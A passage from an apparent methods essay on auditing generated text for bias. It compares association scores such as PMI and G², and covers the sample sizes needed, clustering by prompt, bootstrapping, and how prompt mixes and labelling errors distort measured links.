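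Two lists can also differ almost completely while both are mostly correct. Gu, Pan and Liu (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Collocation Extraction Methods*, applied sixteen scores to adjacent words in a Chinese newspaper and checked the top 2,000 pairs for each by hand. The scores fell into two groups whose lists barely overlapped, except for MI3, which shared pairs with both. About 70% of the pairs from the least accurate score were collocations, compared with 89% from MI3, the most accurate. The choice of score affected which collocations the researchers found more than how many they found.

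Spina, Fioravanti and colleagues (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Developing a learner dictionary of collocations* and found that no statistic was consistently best. PMI did best among 84 scores in a study of Czech, MI2 in one study of English, and MI3 in the work by Su and colleagues. In a study of three languages, plain frequency did as well as the association scores.

### From word pairs to audits

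MI3 does well at finding collocations, but that is a poor reason to choose it for an audit. In the invented audit, MI3 is 17.9 for "family", which has no association, and 17.0 for "poor", which has a real one, so ranking by MI3 would put "family" above "poor". This matters less for collocations, because chance rarely explains why a word pair keeps recurring in a large corpus.

Dice favoured rare pairs in the studies by Su and by Gu and colleagues, but common labels in Open Images. Two rare words that always occur together have a Dice score of 1, but in an audit one side of every pair is a large group, which keeps the Dice score of any rare concept close to zero. For a similar reason, an auditor who calculates the difference in rates (Delta P) from group to concept will get a list of common concepts, although Gu and colleagues found that Delta P favoured rare pairs in both directions.

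The influence of base rates on PMI also varies across datasets. *PromptNCE* (2026) computed PMI from three sets of human responses and checked how well the overall frequency of each response alone could reproduce the PMI ranking. The correlation was 0.86 for word associations, so most of that ranking reflected how common the words were. It was 0.77 for labels that people gave to emotions in text and −0.03 for judgements about how two sentences relate. An auditor can run the same check by comparing the PMI ranking with a ranking by base rate alone.

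The collocations that linguists use to test these scores are another obstacle. A collocation is a habitual expression, and people may be more willing to call a pair habitual if they have seen it often, which gives an advantage to scores that favour frequency. This effect depends on who is judging. When Spina and colleagues asked experts which Italian collocations belonged in a dictionary for learners, ratings rose with the strength of association but often fell with frequency. An auditor is instead looking for concepts that a model includes more often for one group than for another.

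The results for singletons probably carry over, because they reflect a lack of data more than the definition of a collocation. The dependence on list length probably carries over too, although the length at which one score overtakes another will vary between audits.

### Audits of generated text

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared these scores on a generative model's outputs and checked them against known links. One difficulty is that nobody knows how strong a model's associations are. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) faced this problem in *RPAM* when they developed a score based on the probabilities a model assigns to words, so they compared the score with human ratings and with the model's own answers. For one chatbot, the score had a correlation of 0.73 with the chatbot's ratings of how pleasant 399 words were. This is a reasonable way to validate a score,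 but their score doesn't use counts of outputs, so the result can't help an auditor choose between G² and nPMI.

Audits of similar material use different statistics. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) measures the direction of a bias in generated stories with a log ratio of probabilities, and its overall size with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions of adjectives are. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* uses the PMI gap, which is also a log ratio of rates, so the two studies measure direction in compatible ways. The divergence, however, gives one total for all adjectives, so it can't be compared with a score for a single concept.

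A large study of bedtime stories shows how much findings can depend on the choice of statistic. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to write stories for either a daughter or a son, and collected 62,873 stories. They counted words related to agency, such as those about ability and assertiveness, and words related to communion, such as those about warmth and relationships.

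| Words per 1,000 | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +2.74 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −3.33 | −6.7% |

The larger change in stories for sons is the extra agency if measured by ratio, and the missing communion if measured by subtraction. Both descriptions are correct, but they could lead to different headlines.

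The unit of counting matters even more. Agency words and communion words each appeared in over 98% of the stories for both daughters and sons. If the researchers had recorded only whether a story contained such words, the ratio between the rates for daughters and sons could not have exceeded about 1.02, and the difference would have almost disappeared. Counting each concept once per output is therefore a poor choice for concepts that nearly every output contains.

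Filters can also remove findings before anyone ranks them. According to Giskard, an AI testing company, *StereoTales* first compared whole attributes, such as income and education, and kept only pairs with a medium or large Cramér's V. For a two-by-two table, V is the square root of the ratio of chi-square to the number of outputs. In the invented audit, V is 0.08 for "poor" and 0.07 for both "indebted" and "eviction", so all three would fall below 0.3, the usual minimum for a medium effect. *StereoTales* calculates V for attributes with several values each, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but its filter could still remove a strong link between two uncommon values.

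Human judgement can partly substitute for a ground truth. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked three reviewers to compare 50 pairs of stories on qualities such as warmth and problem-solving. The reviewers agreed with each other consistently, but their ratings matched the differences in word rates better for some qualities than for others. The researchers didn't try other scores on the same pairs. Doing so would show which score best matches the differences readers notice, and it would require no new stories or ratings.

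## How many outputs are needed?

The noise in any of these scores depends on how many outputs contain the concept, so an auditor needs a larger sample when the concept is rarer or the link the audit should detect is weaker.

### Occurrences and outputs

For a rare concept, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio of rates is approximately:

Standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/c)

As before, a and c are the numbers of outputs that contain the concept, in the group and in the rest.

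Suppose a concept appears in 40 stories about group A and 20 about group B. With 1,000 stories about each group, the ratio of rates is 2 and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. If the same 40 and 20 occurrences came from 100,000 stories about each group, the ratio and the interval would be practically unchanged. The additional stories show that the concept is rarer, but they add almost no evidence on whether the model links it to A. The auditor needs four times as many occurrences to halve the standard error.

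### The sample size for a given ratio

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a link that exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. To reach 80% power at a 5% significance level, the logarithm of the true ratio has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true value has to be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

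For a doubling, the logarithm is 0.693, so the standard error can be at most 0.693 ÷ 2.8, or 0.247. Squaring this gives 1/a + 1/c = 0.061. If both groups have the same number of outputs, a is twice c, and the solution is about 49 occurrences in one group and 25 in the other. For any ratio r, the formulas are:

c = (1 + 1/r) × (2.8 ÷ ln r)²

a = r × c

Dividing c by the concept's rate in the comparison group gives the number of outputs needed per group.

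| True ratio of rates | Occurrences needed | Outputs per group, 1% rate | Outputs per group, 0.1% rate | Outputs per group, 1% rate, 1,000 concepts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 119 and 80 | 7,960 | 79,600 | 24,300 |
| 2 | 49 and 25 | 2,450 | 24,500 | 7,490 |
| 3 | 26 and 9 | 870 | 8,670 | 2,650 |

The invented audit has 1,000 stories about A and 9,000 about everyone else. It can detect a doubling if the concept's rate outside A is at least about 1%. At that rate, a doubling would produce 20 occurrences with A and 90 without. If half the stories were about A, roughly 4,900 in total would be enough. Adding more stories about other people would help little, because the auditor would still need 16 occurrences with A even if the number of other stories were unlimited.

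### Testing many concepts

The last column of the table applies the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, which lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.005%. The estimate must then be 4.06 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Adding 0.84 gives 4.9 instead of 2.8, and because the required sample size is proportional to the square of this sum, it roughly triples.

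The number of outputs needed rises slowly after that. Compared with a single test, the auditor needs 1.7 times as many outputs for 10 concepts, 2.4 times for 100, 3.1 times for 1,000 and 3.7 times for 10,000. Extending a search from 1,000 concepts to 10,000 therefore takes only about a fifth more outputs, although most of the additional concepts will probably be too rare to test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/1,000, the second with 5% × 2/1,000, and so on. Every concept up to the last one that passes goes on the list. If 50 concepts pass, the effective cut-off is 0.25%, and the sample needs to be about twice as large as for a single test, rather than three times as large. However, up to about 5% of the listed links may be false on average.

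Alternatively, the auditor can use one batch of outputs to choose 20 promising concepts and a fresh batch to test them. The correction then covers 20 tests, which also gives a cut-off of 0.25%. The auditor can't reuse the first batch for the test, since the concepts looked promising there partly by chance.

### What a fixed sample can detect

If the budget is fixed, the auditor can instead calculate the smallest effect the sample would probably reveal. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this for seven language models that made decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 of the applications for each task and proposed concepts that might sway the decision, such as religion or formal writing. The researchers then produced two versions of each application that differed only in one concept, and compared the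 decisions.

Their test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the concept has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The smallest effect they could detect, assuming that 20% of decisions changed, was:

| Pairs of applications | 5% significance level | 0.1% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
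| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

The points are percentage points of difference between the two acceptance rates, which is Delta P. The stricter level applies because the researchers tested 30 to 190 concepts per model and used a Bonferroni correction. At their usual sample sizes, they could reliably detect differences of 4 to 5 points.

The 52 biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found averaged only 3.4 points, and the smallest was 1.5. They attribute the detection of the smallest ones to larger samples or less strict corrections. It probably also helped that as few as 5% of decisions changed in some tests, which would halve the smallest detectable effect. They probably missed many biases of 2 or 3 points, and some of those they did find probably look larger than they are, since a weak effect passes a strict test mainly when chance exaggerates it.

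Only 35 of the 52 biases have a 95% interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter test. The intervals are too wide because they come from a method for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing.

Pairing helps less with rare concepts. Two stories from matching prompts will seldom both contain a concept that appears in 1% of stories, so nearly every occurrence produces a pair that differs. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400 pairs, almost the same as the 2,450 stories per group in the first table.

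Arcuschin and colleagues also saved about a third of their model calls by testing in stages. They began with 200 applications per concept and doubled the number at each stage. At every stage, they dropped concepts with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance, and stopped early if the evidence was strong enough. The early stages had much stricter significance cut-offs than the final one. An auditor who checks each new batch against the ordinary 5% level and stops at the first significant result will report too many false links.

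### When a concept never appears

By the rule of three, if none of n outputs contains a concept, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance that n independent outputs all lack a concept with rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By the exact formula, an auditor needs 299 outputs without the concept to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

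In the invented audit, a concept that is missing from all 1,000 stories about A could still have a rate of 0.3% there. Its absence therefore suggests a shortage only if the concept appears in more than about 0.3% of the other stories, or 27 of 9,000. The exact test gave nearly the same threshold, 29. "Smuggler" appears in none of the 9,000 other stories, so its rate outside A could be as high as 0.03%. It appears in one of the 1,000 stories about A, so its rate there could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.6%. The two rates might therefore be equal.

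A small sample can miss words that a model does produce. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests whether language models can produce a particular word, using 20 random samples per item. A word that the model gives 10% of the time would be missing from all 20 samples in 12% of cases, and even if the word never appears, its true rate could still be about 14%. When the researchers drew another 20 samples for the items they had classed as failures, the word appeared for 11.2% of the English items and 4.5% of the Chinese ones.

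### Outputs that resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent outputs. A hundred stories from one prompt about a hospital visit will share characters, settings and problems, so they contain less information than a hundred stories from different prompts. The effective sample size is the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative:

Effective sample size = outputs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

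Here m is the number of outputs per prompt. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two outputs are if they come from the same prompt. It is 0 if sharing a prompt makes no difference and 1 if all outputs from a prompt are the same. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to the survey statistician Kish.

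Even a small correlation between observations of the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether language models' earlier answers in a conversation influence their later judgments of code, online comments and meals. The experiment produced 8,387 observations from 12 models, but on only 63 items, or about 133 observations per item. The intraclass correlation was only 0.066, but the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7, so the 8,387 observations carried about as much information as 870 independent ones. More repetitions would hardly have helped, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of items divided by the intraclass correlation, or about 950.

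Tests of ability have the same problem when several questions share a text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large.

The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If 1,000 stories are worth only 550 independent ones, a concept that never appears could have a rate of up to about 0.55% instead of 0.3%.

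### Lists in one response

An auditor can save money by asking for twenty short stories in a single response, but they won't be twenty independent draws, because the earlier stories influence the later ones. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) compared such lists with separate draws. It kept the lists to ten items because longer ones became very repetitive with the smaller models. In one list of random sentences, every sentence had the form noun, verb, noun.

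Later work found similar patterns. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), some lists of supposedly random values repeated every ten items, and the first values were skewed the same way across lists. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports that successive values in a list were strongly correlated, although the list as a whole matched the requested distribution better than values from separate requests did.

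*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also found that models matched a requested distribution better when they wrote a list of values than when they gave one value per request. The best of 11 models passed a statistical test for 40% of the distributions with lists, but 10 of the 11 passed for none with single values.

This is a poor reason to use lists in an audit. The researchers were checking whether the model reproduced a distribution they had specified, such as every number being equally likely, but an auditor has no such target. If a model makes 90% of nurses women when people ask for one story, the audit should report 90%, even if a list of twenty stories would have been more balanced. Lists make sense if users will also ask for lists, but then each list counts as one cluster, like the outputs of a single prompt.

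Each request also needs its own conversation. In Temkit's experiment, five earlier answers shifted a model's judgement about as much as fifty did, and Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item.

### More outputs per prompt or more prompts?

Suppose one prompt in ten involves money. A concept appears in 10% of the stories from those prompts and in none of the others, so its overall rate, p, is 1%. The intraclass correlation is the variance of the rate across prompts divided by the total variance, p(1 − p). Here it is 0.0009 ÷ 0.0099, or 0.09.

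| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total stories | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,500 |

One story from each of 1,000 prompts provides as much information about the rate as 100 stories from each of 100 prompts, while requiring a tenth as many stories. Le Jeune and colleagues followed this principle by running each prompt once, so the 36 stories for each attribute value, per model and language, came from 36 different scenarios.

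Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of an average score among its sources. For a single model, leaving out the smaller terms, the formula is:

Variance ≈ (item variance ÷ N) + (wording variance ÷ V) + (item-by-wording variance ÷ NV) + (repeat variance ÷ NVR)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings for each item, and R the number of times the model answers each wording. Raising R shrinks only the last term, while raising N shrinks every term except the one for wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions, then for new wordings once the questions ran out.

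The best balance between asking more questions and repeating each one depends on the material. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed how many brands language models name when asked for recommendations. For 250 different questions, each put to three models five times, 84% of the variance was between combinations of model and question, and 16% came from repeated runs. For five versions of one question about gifts, each put to one model ten times, differences between the versions accounted for 7% of the variance.

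Żatuchin uses these shares to calculate reliability, meaning how well the averages distinguish one question from another:

Reliability = question variance ÷ (question variance + run variance ÷ runs)

With the 250 questions, reliability was 0.84 after one run and 0.96 after five. With the five versions of the gift question, it was 0.27 after five runs, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot study instead of a fixed number of runs. The number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 is four times the run variance divided by the question variance. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they came from synthetic data.

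High reliability doesn't mean the sample is large enough for a general claim. If 84% of the variance is between questions, ρ is 0.84, and five answers to one question provide about as much information about the average over all questions as 1.15 answers to different questions. Because answers to the same question vary much less than answers to different questions, one run is enough to tell the questions apart, and more runs add little to the estimate of the overall average. The exact shares apply only to brand counts, and Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method. However, any auditor can run this kind of pilot with concepts instead of brands.

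Repeated runs are useful for a claim about one prompt. In Żatuchin's simulated comparison of two versions of a prompt, a standard rank test had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference in brand counts with five runs of each version. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate the share of women for each of 3,217 prompts, such as "a person is mowing the lawn". They wrote each prompt in five wordings and generated 40 images per wording with each model, for a total of 200, then dropped prompts with fewer than 100 usable images. With 100 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

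Repeats can also help when an audit compares two groups using the same scenarios. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on the same questions and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so its difficulty largely cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to be about 11 percentage points to be significant without pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

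The same could happen in an audit. If money prompts make debt more common in stories about everyone, using those prompts equally for both groups removes most of the problem. The design effect for a single rate then overstates the uncertainty of the comparison. If the model links A to debt only in stories about hospitals, the difference between the groups varies by scenario, so the auditor still needs many scenarios.

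Wang also points out that the choice of questions adds no uncertainty if the conclusion concerns only those questions. An auditor who reports on 36 named scenarios can treat them as fixed, but one who makes a claim about the model's stories in general can't.

Temperature controls how random the outputs are, and lowering it is a bad way to reduce noise. Miller warns that doing so changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the differences between questions. For example, a concept that appears in 30% of a prompt's stories at the normal temperature might never appear at the lowest one.

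### Bootstrapping by prompt

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and it works with any of the association scores. To bootstrap by prompt, the auditor randomly draws as many prompts as the original audit used, with replacement. The auditor keeps all the outputs from each prompt drawn, recalculates the score, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores forms the interval. If both groups used the same scenarios, the auditor should draw whole scenarios, keeping both groups' outputs for each one.

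Resampling individual outputs would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. In Temkit's tests on online comments, a conventional test that treated every observation as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million. Resampling the 21 comments instead gave a 95% interval for the effect of −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty of an association that rests on a single story. Some resamples leave out the only smuggler story, and in the others every smuggler story is about A, so the ratio of rates is either undefined or infinite. The method also works poorly with few prompts. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for a related correction to standard errors, and puts the false positive rate at 8% to 12%, instead of the intended 5%, with 11 to 20 clusters.

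With very few clusters, even a large number of outputs can't establish a difference. In Żatuchin's data on gifts, Google's Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones, based on 20 answers for each. But the prompts covered only two male and two female relations. There are six ways to label two of the four relations male and two female, and swapping the labels gives a difference of the same size. A two-sided test that reshuffles whole relations therefore can't give a probability below one in three, however many times the model answers.

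## How do prompts and labelling distort the counts?

Collecting more outputs reduces noise, but it can't correct a mistake that comes from the prompts or the extractor. If the same mistake affects 100,000 stories, the auditor gets a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

### The mix of prompts

The number of prompts for each group affects the base rate of every concept. Suppose the 9,000 stories about other people in the invented audit include some about group B, 15% of which feature poverty. The auditor could double A's share of the 10,000 stories and shrink the other groups' shares in proportion. Or the auditor could keep the original stories and add 5,000 about homeless people, where 80% of these new stories feature poverty.

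| | Original audit | A's share doubled | Homeless people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about A | 1,000 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 15,000 |
| Rate of "poor" with A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Base rate of "poor" | 20% | 21.1% | 40% |
| Lift with A | 1.5 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| PMI with A (bits) | 0.58 | 0.51 | −0.42 |
| Odds ratio, A against the rest | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| Rate with A ÷ rate with B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

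The model writes about A the same way in all three columns. Doubling A's share of the prompts barely changes the lift of "poor", but it reduces the lift of "indebted" from 3 to 2.45 and that of "eviction" from 8 to 4.5. At a 40% share, "indebted" would have a lift of 1.8, below the minimum of 2 that Le Jeune and colleagues required.

Adding homeless people to the sample reverses the finding. Group A now seems negatively associated with poverty, because poverty is now more common in the sample's stories. The change in A's share did not affect the odds ratio, but this change reverses it, because the odds ratio compares A with the rest of the sample, which is now different. Only the ratio between two fixed groups stays the same. An auditor who wants others to be able to compare results should choose a fixed reference group or publish each group's rate.

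The ratio of how often a theme appears in stories about group A to how often it appears in stories about group B can mislead if the two groups get different scenarios. Suppose a model mentions debt in 10% of stories about money and in no others, whoever the protagonist is. If half of A's prompts involve money but only a tenth of B's do, debt will appear in 5% of the stories about A and 1% of those about B, a ratio of 5 that comes entirely from the prompts.

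### Asking for words the model would seldom choose

Some auditors push a model away from its usual answers. In *BiasDora*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) looked for associations that nobody had thought to test for. They took about 400 descriptions of people from an existing bias dataset and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to complete sentences such as "This pierced person is a t_". The models did this ten times for each letter of the alphabet, in five versions of the sentence. The researchers supplied the letter because, without it, the models tended to repeat a few highly probable words.

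They scored each pair of a description and a word by tf-idf, a statistic from search engines. Its standard form is:

tf-idf = times the word appears with the description × ln (all descriptions ÷ descriptions the word appears with)

The logarithm lowers the score of words that appear with many descriptions. But it depends only on whether a word appears with a description, not how often. A word that appears at least once with every description therefore scores zero, even if nine-tenths of its appearances are with one group. The score also doesn't use an expected count. Raj and colleagues mention PMI as an alternative.

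Next, they kept the pairs whose scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, and applied a significance test at the 5% level. For GPT-4o and the singular version of the sentence, the first step reduced 44,085 associations to 21,743, and the second reduced those to 1,024. The first filter is a strange choice, since it seems to discard the highest scores along with the lowest. The final count is also unimpressive, because a 5% test could pass about 1,087 of the 21,743 pairs even if none were associated. The published data include p-values with a Bonferroni correction, so readers can apply a stricter cut-off.

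The letters have a large effect on what these associations mean. How often a model uses a word for a group depends on two things:

P(word given group) = P(first letter given group) × P(word given group and first letter)

*BiasDora* roughly measures how often a model chooses a word for a group once the first letter is set, while the prompt fixes the chance of each letter at 1 in 26. One of GPT-4o's associations was between "Italian" and "kidnapper". Suppose the model gave "kidnapper" in five of the ten completions for K. The word would then make up 1.9% of all completions for "Italian". If the model, writing freely, used a word beginning with K in only one in a thousand descriptions, and half of those words were still "kidnapper", it would appear in about 0.05% of descriptions.

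Rare letters distort the counts most. X gets as many completions as S, although few English words that describe a person begin with X. GPT-4o repeated "xenophobic" and "zealous" for many groups, and the published examples include a link between "women" and "xenophobic". Raj and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to a limited vocabulary, but the rare letters are probably the main reason.

The method can still reveal a difference between groups. If a model completes K with "kidnapper" for one nationality and "kind" for another, the shared letter can't account for the difference. An auditor could treat such words as candidates and then count how often they appear in ordinary stories.

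### Contradictory results from different settings

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) tested how much the details of an audit affect its results. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3, both now obsolete, complete sentence openings about different groups, and used software to rate the completions for qualities such as toxicity. They measured bias as one group's average score divided by another's.

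Almost every choice changed the result:

| What changed | Groups compared | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for rating sentiment | Women ÷ men | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Set of prompts (toxicity) | Women ÷ men | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Length, from 10 to 40 tokens (toxicity) | Sikhism ÷ Hinduism | 18 | 3.8 |
| The most toxic completion or the ten most toxic | Hispanic and Latino ÷ European Americans | 1.32 | 1.05 |

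Changing the temperature could reverse which gender received the more toxic completions. With GPT-3, two popular toxicity tools gave ratios of 1.83 and 0.85 for the same set of prompts.

Some of these contradictions are less serious than they look. Both sentiment ratios are close to 1, and Akyürek and colleagues don't give intervals for them. Toxicity and sentiment are also different, so a model could be biased in one but not the other. The disagreement between the two toxicity tools is more serious, because both are meant to measure the same thing.

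### Comparing people or describing one

Newer models also give very different results depending on the format of the question. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converted existing bias tests into two formats. In one, the model answered yes or no about a single person or statement, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the other, it had to choose between two, such as Mary and James. The researchers asked each comparison in both orders so that any tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

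The gap between how often a model favours each side ranges from 0, for no preference, to 1, for always choosing the same side. On one set of gender stereotypes, OSS-120B had a gap of 0.06 when it judged statements separately and 0.77 when it had to choose a side, which means it chose the same side about 88% of the time. The pattern was similar across 19 open models, and comparisons usually produced larger gaps in larger models. The two formats gave similar results when the question contained enough information to answer it.

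A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. If a model rates one option as slightly more plausible and always picks it, its gap will be 1. Forced choices are therefore useful for detecting a preference but are a poor measure of how often it would affect a story. The direction of the preference also varied. Models favoured women in scenarios about opportunities and attributed toxic statements to men.

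Asking the models to reason before answering widened the gaps in comparisons. Without reasoning, OSS-120B's gap on the same stereotypes was zero. But *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced bias on a word-association test, where the model matches words with names such as "Ben" and "Julia". The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used a similar test on seven models that showed no bias when asked directly, and most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

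Marcuzzi and colleagues also told models to answer at random and concluded that most didn't. This was true of several older models, but Qwen3.6-35B's gap on the gender stereotypes fell from 0.69 to 0.03. An instruction in the prompt can thus almost eliminate a measured preference without changing the model.

Prompt details that seem irrelevant can also affect the results. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 13 models the same choice between a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated, while varying the setting. In their detailed test of six models, setting the question in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped choices by up to 9 points. Presenting the question as gossip raised it by 3 to 7 points in five of the six, although it had the opposite effect on some Llama and Mistral models in a larger test. Describing the observer as someone unlike the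 people in the question raised it by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and hardly at all for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Refusals don't explain these shifts, because the models answered at least 99% of the questions, but the wording of the question might. Basu and Chakraborty asked which option "most people would consider typical", and people in 1990 may have found some stereotypes more typical. A model that accurately described opinion in 1990 would choose more stereotypes for that year without endorsing them. The study is better evidence that results depend on context than that models become more prejudiced when a prompt mentions the past.

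An audit of stories needs prompts that resemble real requests for stories. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user profiles and language lessons. The artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model in these tasks. The results of the three tasks didn't match each other either. The study covered only seven models from two older families, but it gives no reason to expect that one kind of prompt can substitute for another.

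### How an extractor creates a link

Once the outputs exist, the extractor can introduce errors of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of outputs containing a concept in which it finds the concept. Its specificity is the share of outputs without the concept that it correctly leaves unlabelled. The rate that the auditor sees is:

Apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

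Suppose illness appears in 20% of the stories about A and 20% of the other stories, so there is no association. The extractor never labels a healthy character as ill, but it finds 90% of the cases in stories about A and only 60% in the rest, perhaps because the model describes illness more bluntly when it writes about A.

| | Stories | Truly contain illness | Labelled as illness |
|---|---|---|---|
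| Group A | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 180 (18%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 1,800 (20%) | 1,080 (12%) |

Illness now looks 1.5 times as common with A, and G² is 26.8, above the usual cut-off of 3.84. Every statistic in the earlier sections would show a link, and a larger sample would make the link more significant.

The extractor in this example is right about 92.6% of the stories, so a check of overall accuracy might not reveal the problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias results even when accuracy and agreement are high, and that language models may label some writing styles or demographic groups less accurately. A majority vote among three models, as in *StereoTales*, removes some random mistakes but not those all three share.

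An auditor can check for this problem by changing only the group in finished stories, for example by replacing "immigrant" with "local", and running the extractor again. If the labels for illness change, the extractor is reacting to the group. This test wouldn't detect an extractor that misses euphemisms, so the auditor should also have people label a random sample from each group.

### False positives and rare concepts

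When the extractor makes errors equally often for every group, it usually weakens real links instead of creating false ones. If a concept is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases even when the error rate is low. Suppose the extractor finds all ten stories about eviction, eight of which are about A, but also wrongly labels 1% of the remaining stories as being about eviction. It will add about 10 false cases with A and 90 without.

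| | True counts | With 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with A | 0.80% | 1.79% |
| Rate with everyone else | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| Ratio of rates | 36 | 1.75 |
| Delta P | 0.0078 | 0.0077 |

Only about one in eleven of the labelled stories now contains an eviction. The ratio collapses, while Delta P hardly changes because the false positives raise both rates by almost the same amount and cancel out in the subtraction. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a study of AI-designed drugs, derives the general rule:

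Apparent difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

But subtraction doesn't remove the noise that the false cases add to both rates. This Delta P is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it would no longer be significant.

Unequal false positives are worse. If no story contains a concept, but the extractor wrongly finds it in 1% of stories about A and 0.1% of the others, the auditor will count ten cases with A and nine without, which gives a lift of about 5. For rare concepts, it is therefore safer to have someone read every output that the extractor labelled. For "eviction", that would mean reading about 110 stories.

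Reading the labelled outputs won't reveal the cases that the extractor missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked conversations with customer-service software for faults found only about a fifth of the known types. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker is uninformative about the true rate. If an extractor finds only a fifth of the cases, the rule-of-three limit for a concept it never finds in 1,000 outputs rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

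### Correcting for known errors

An auditor who knows the extractor's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to labels from language models:

True rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the illness example, dividing 18% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.6 gives 20% for both groups, and the false link disappears. This correction requires a separate sensitivity for each group. Across all the stories, the extractor's sensitivity is 63%. Dividing both rates by that figure gives 28.6% for A and 19% for the rest, so the ratio is still 1.5.

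Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger when language models graded the answers of two other models. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Error rates could differ between groups in an audit in the same way.

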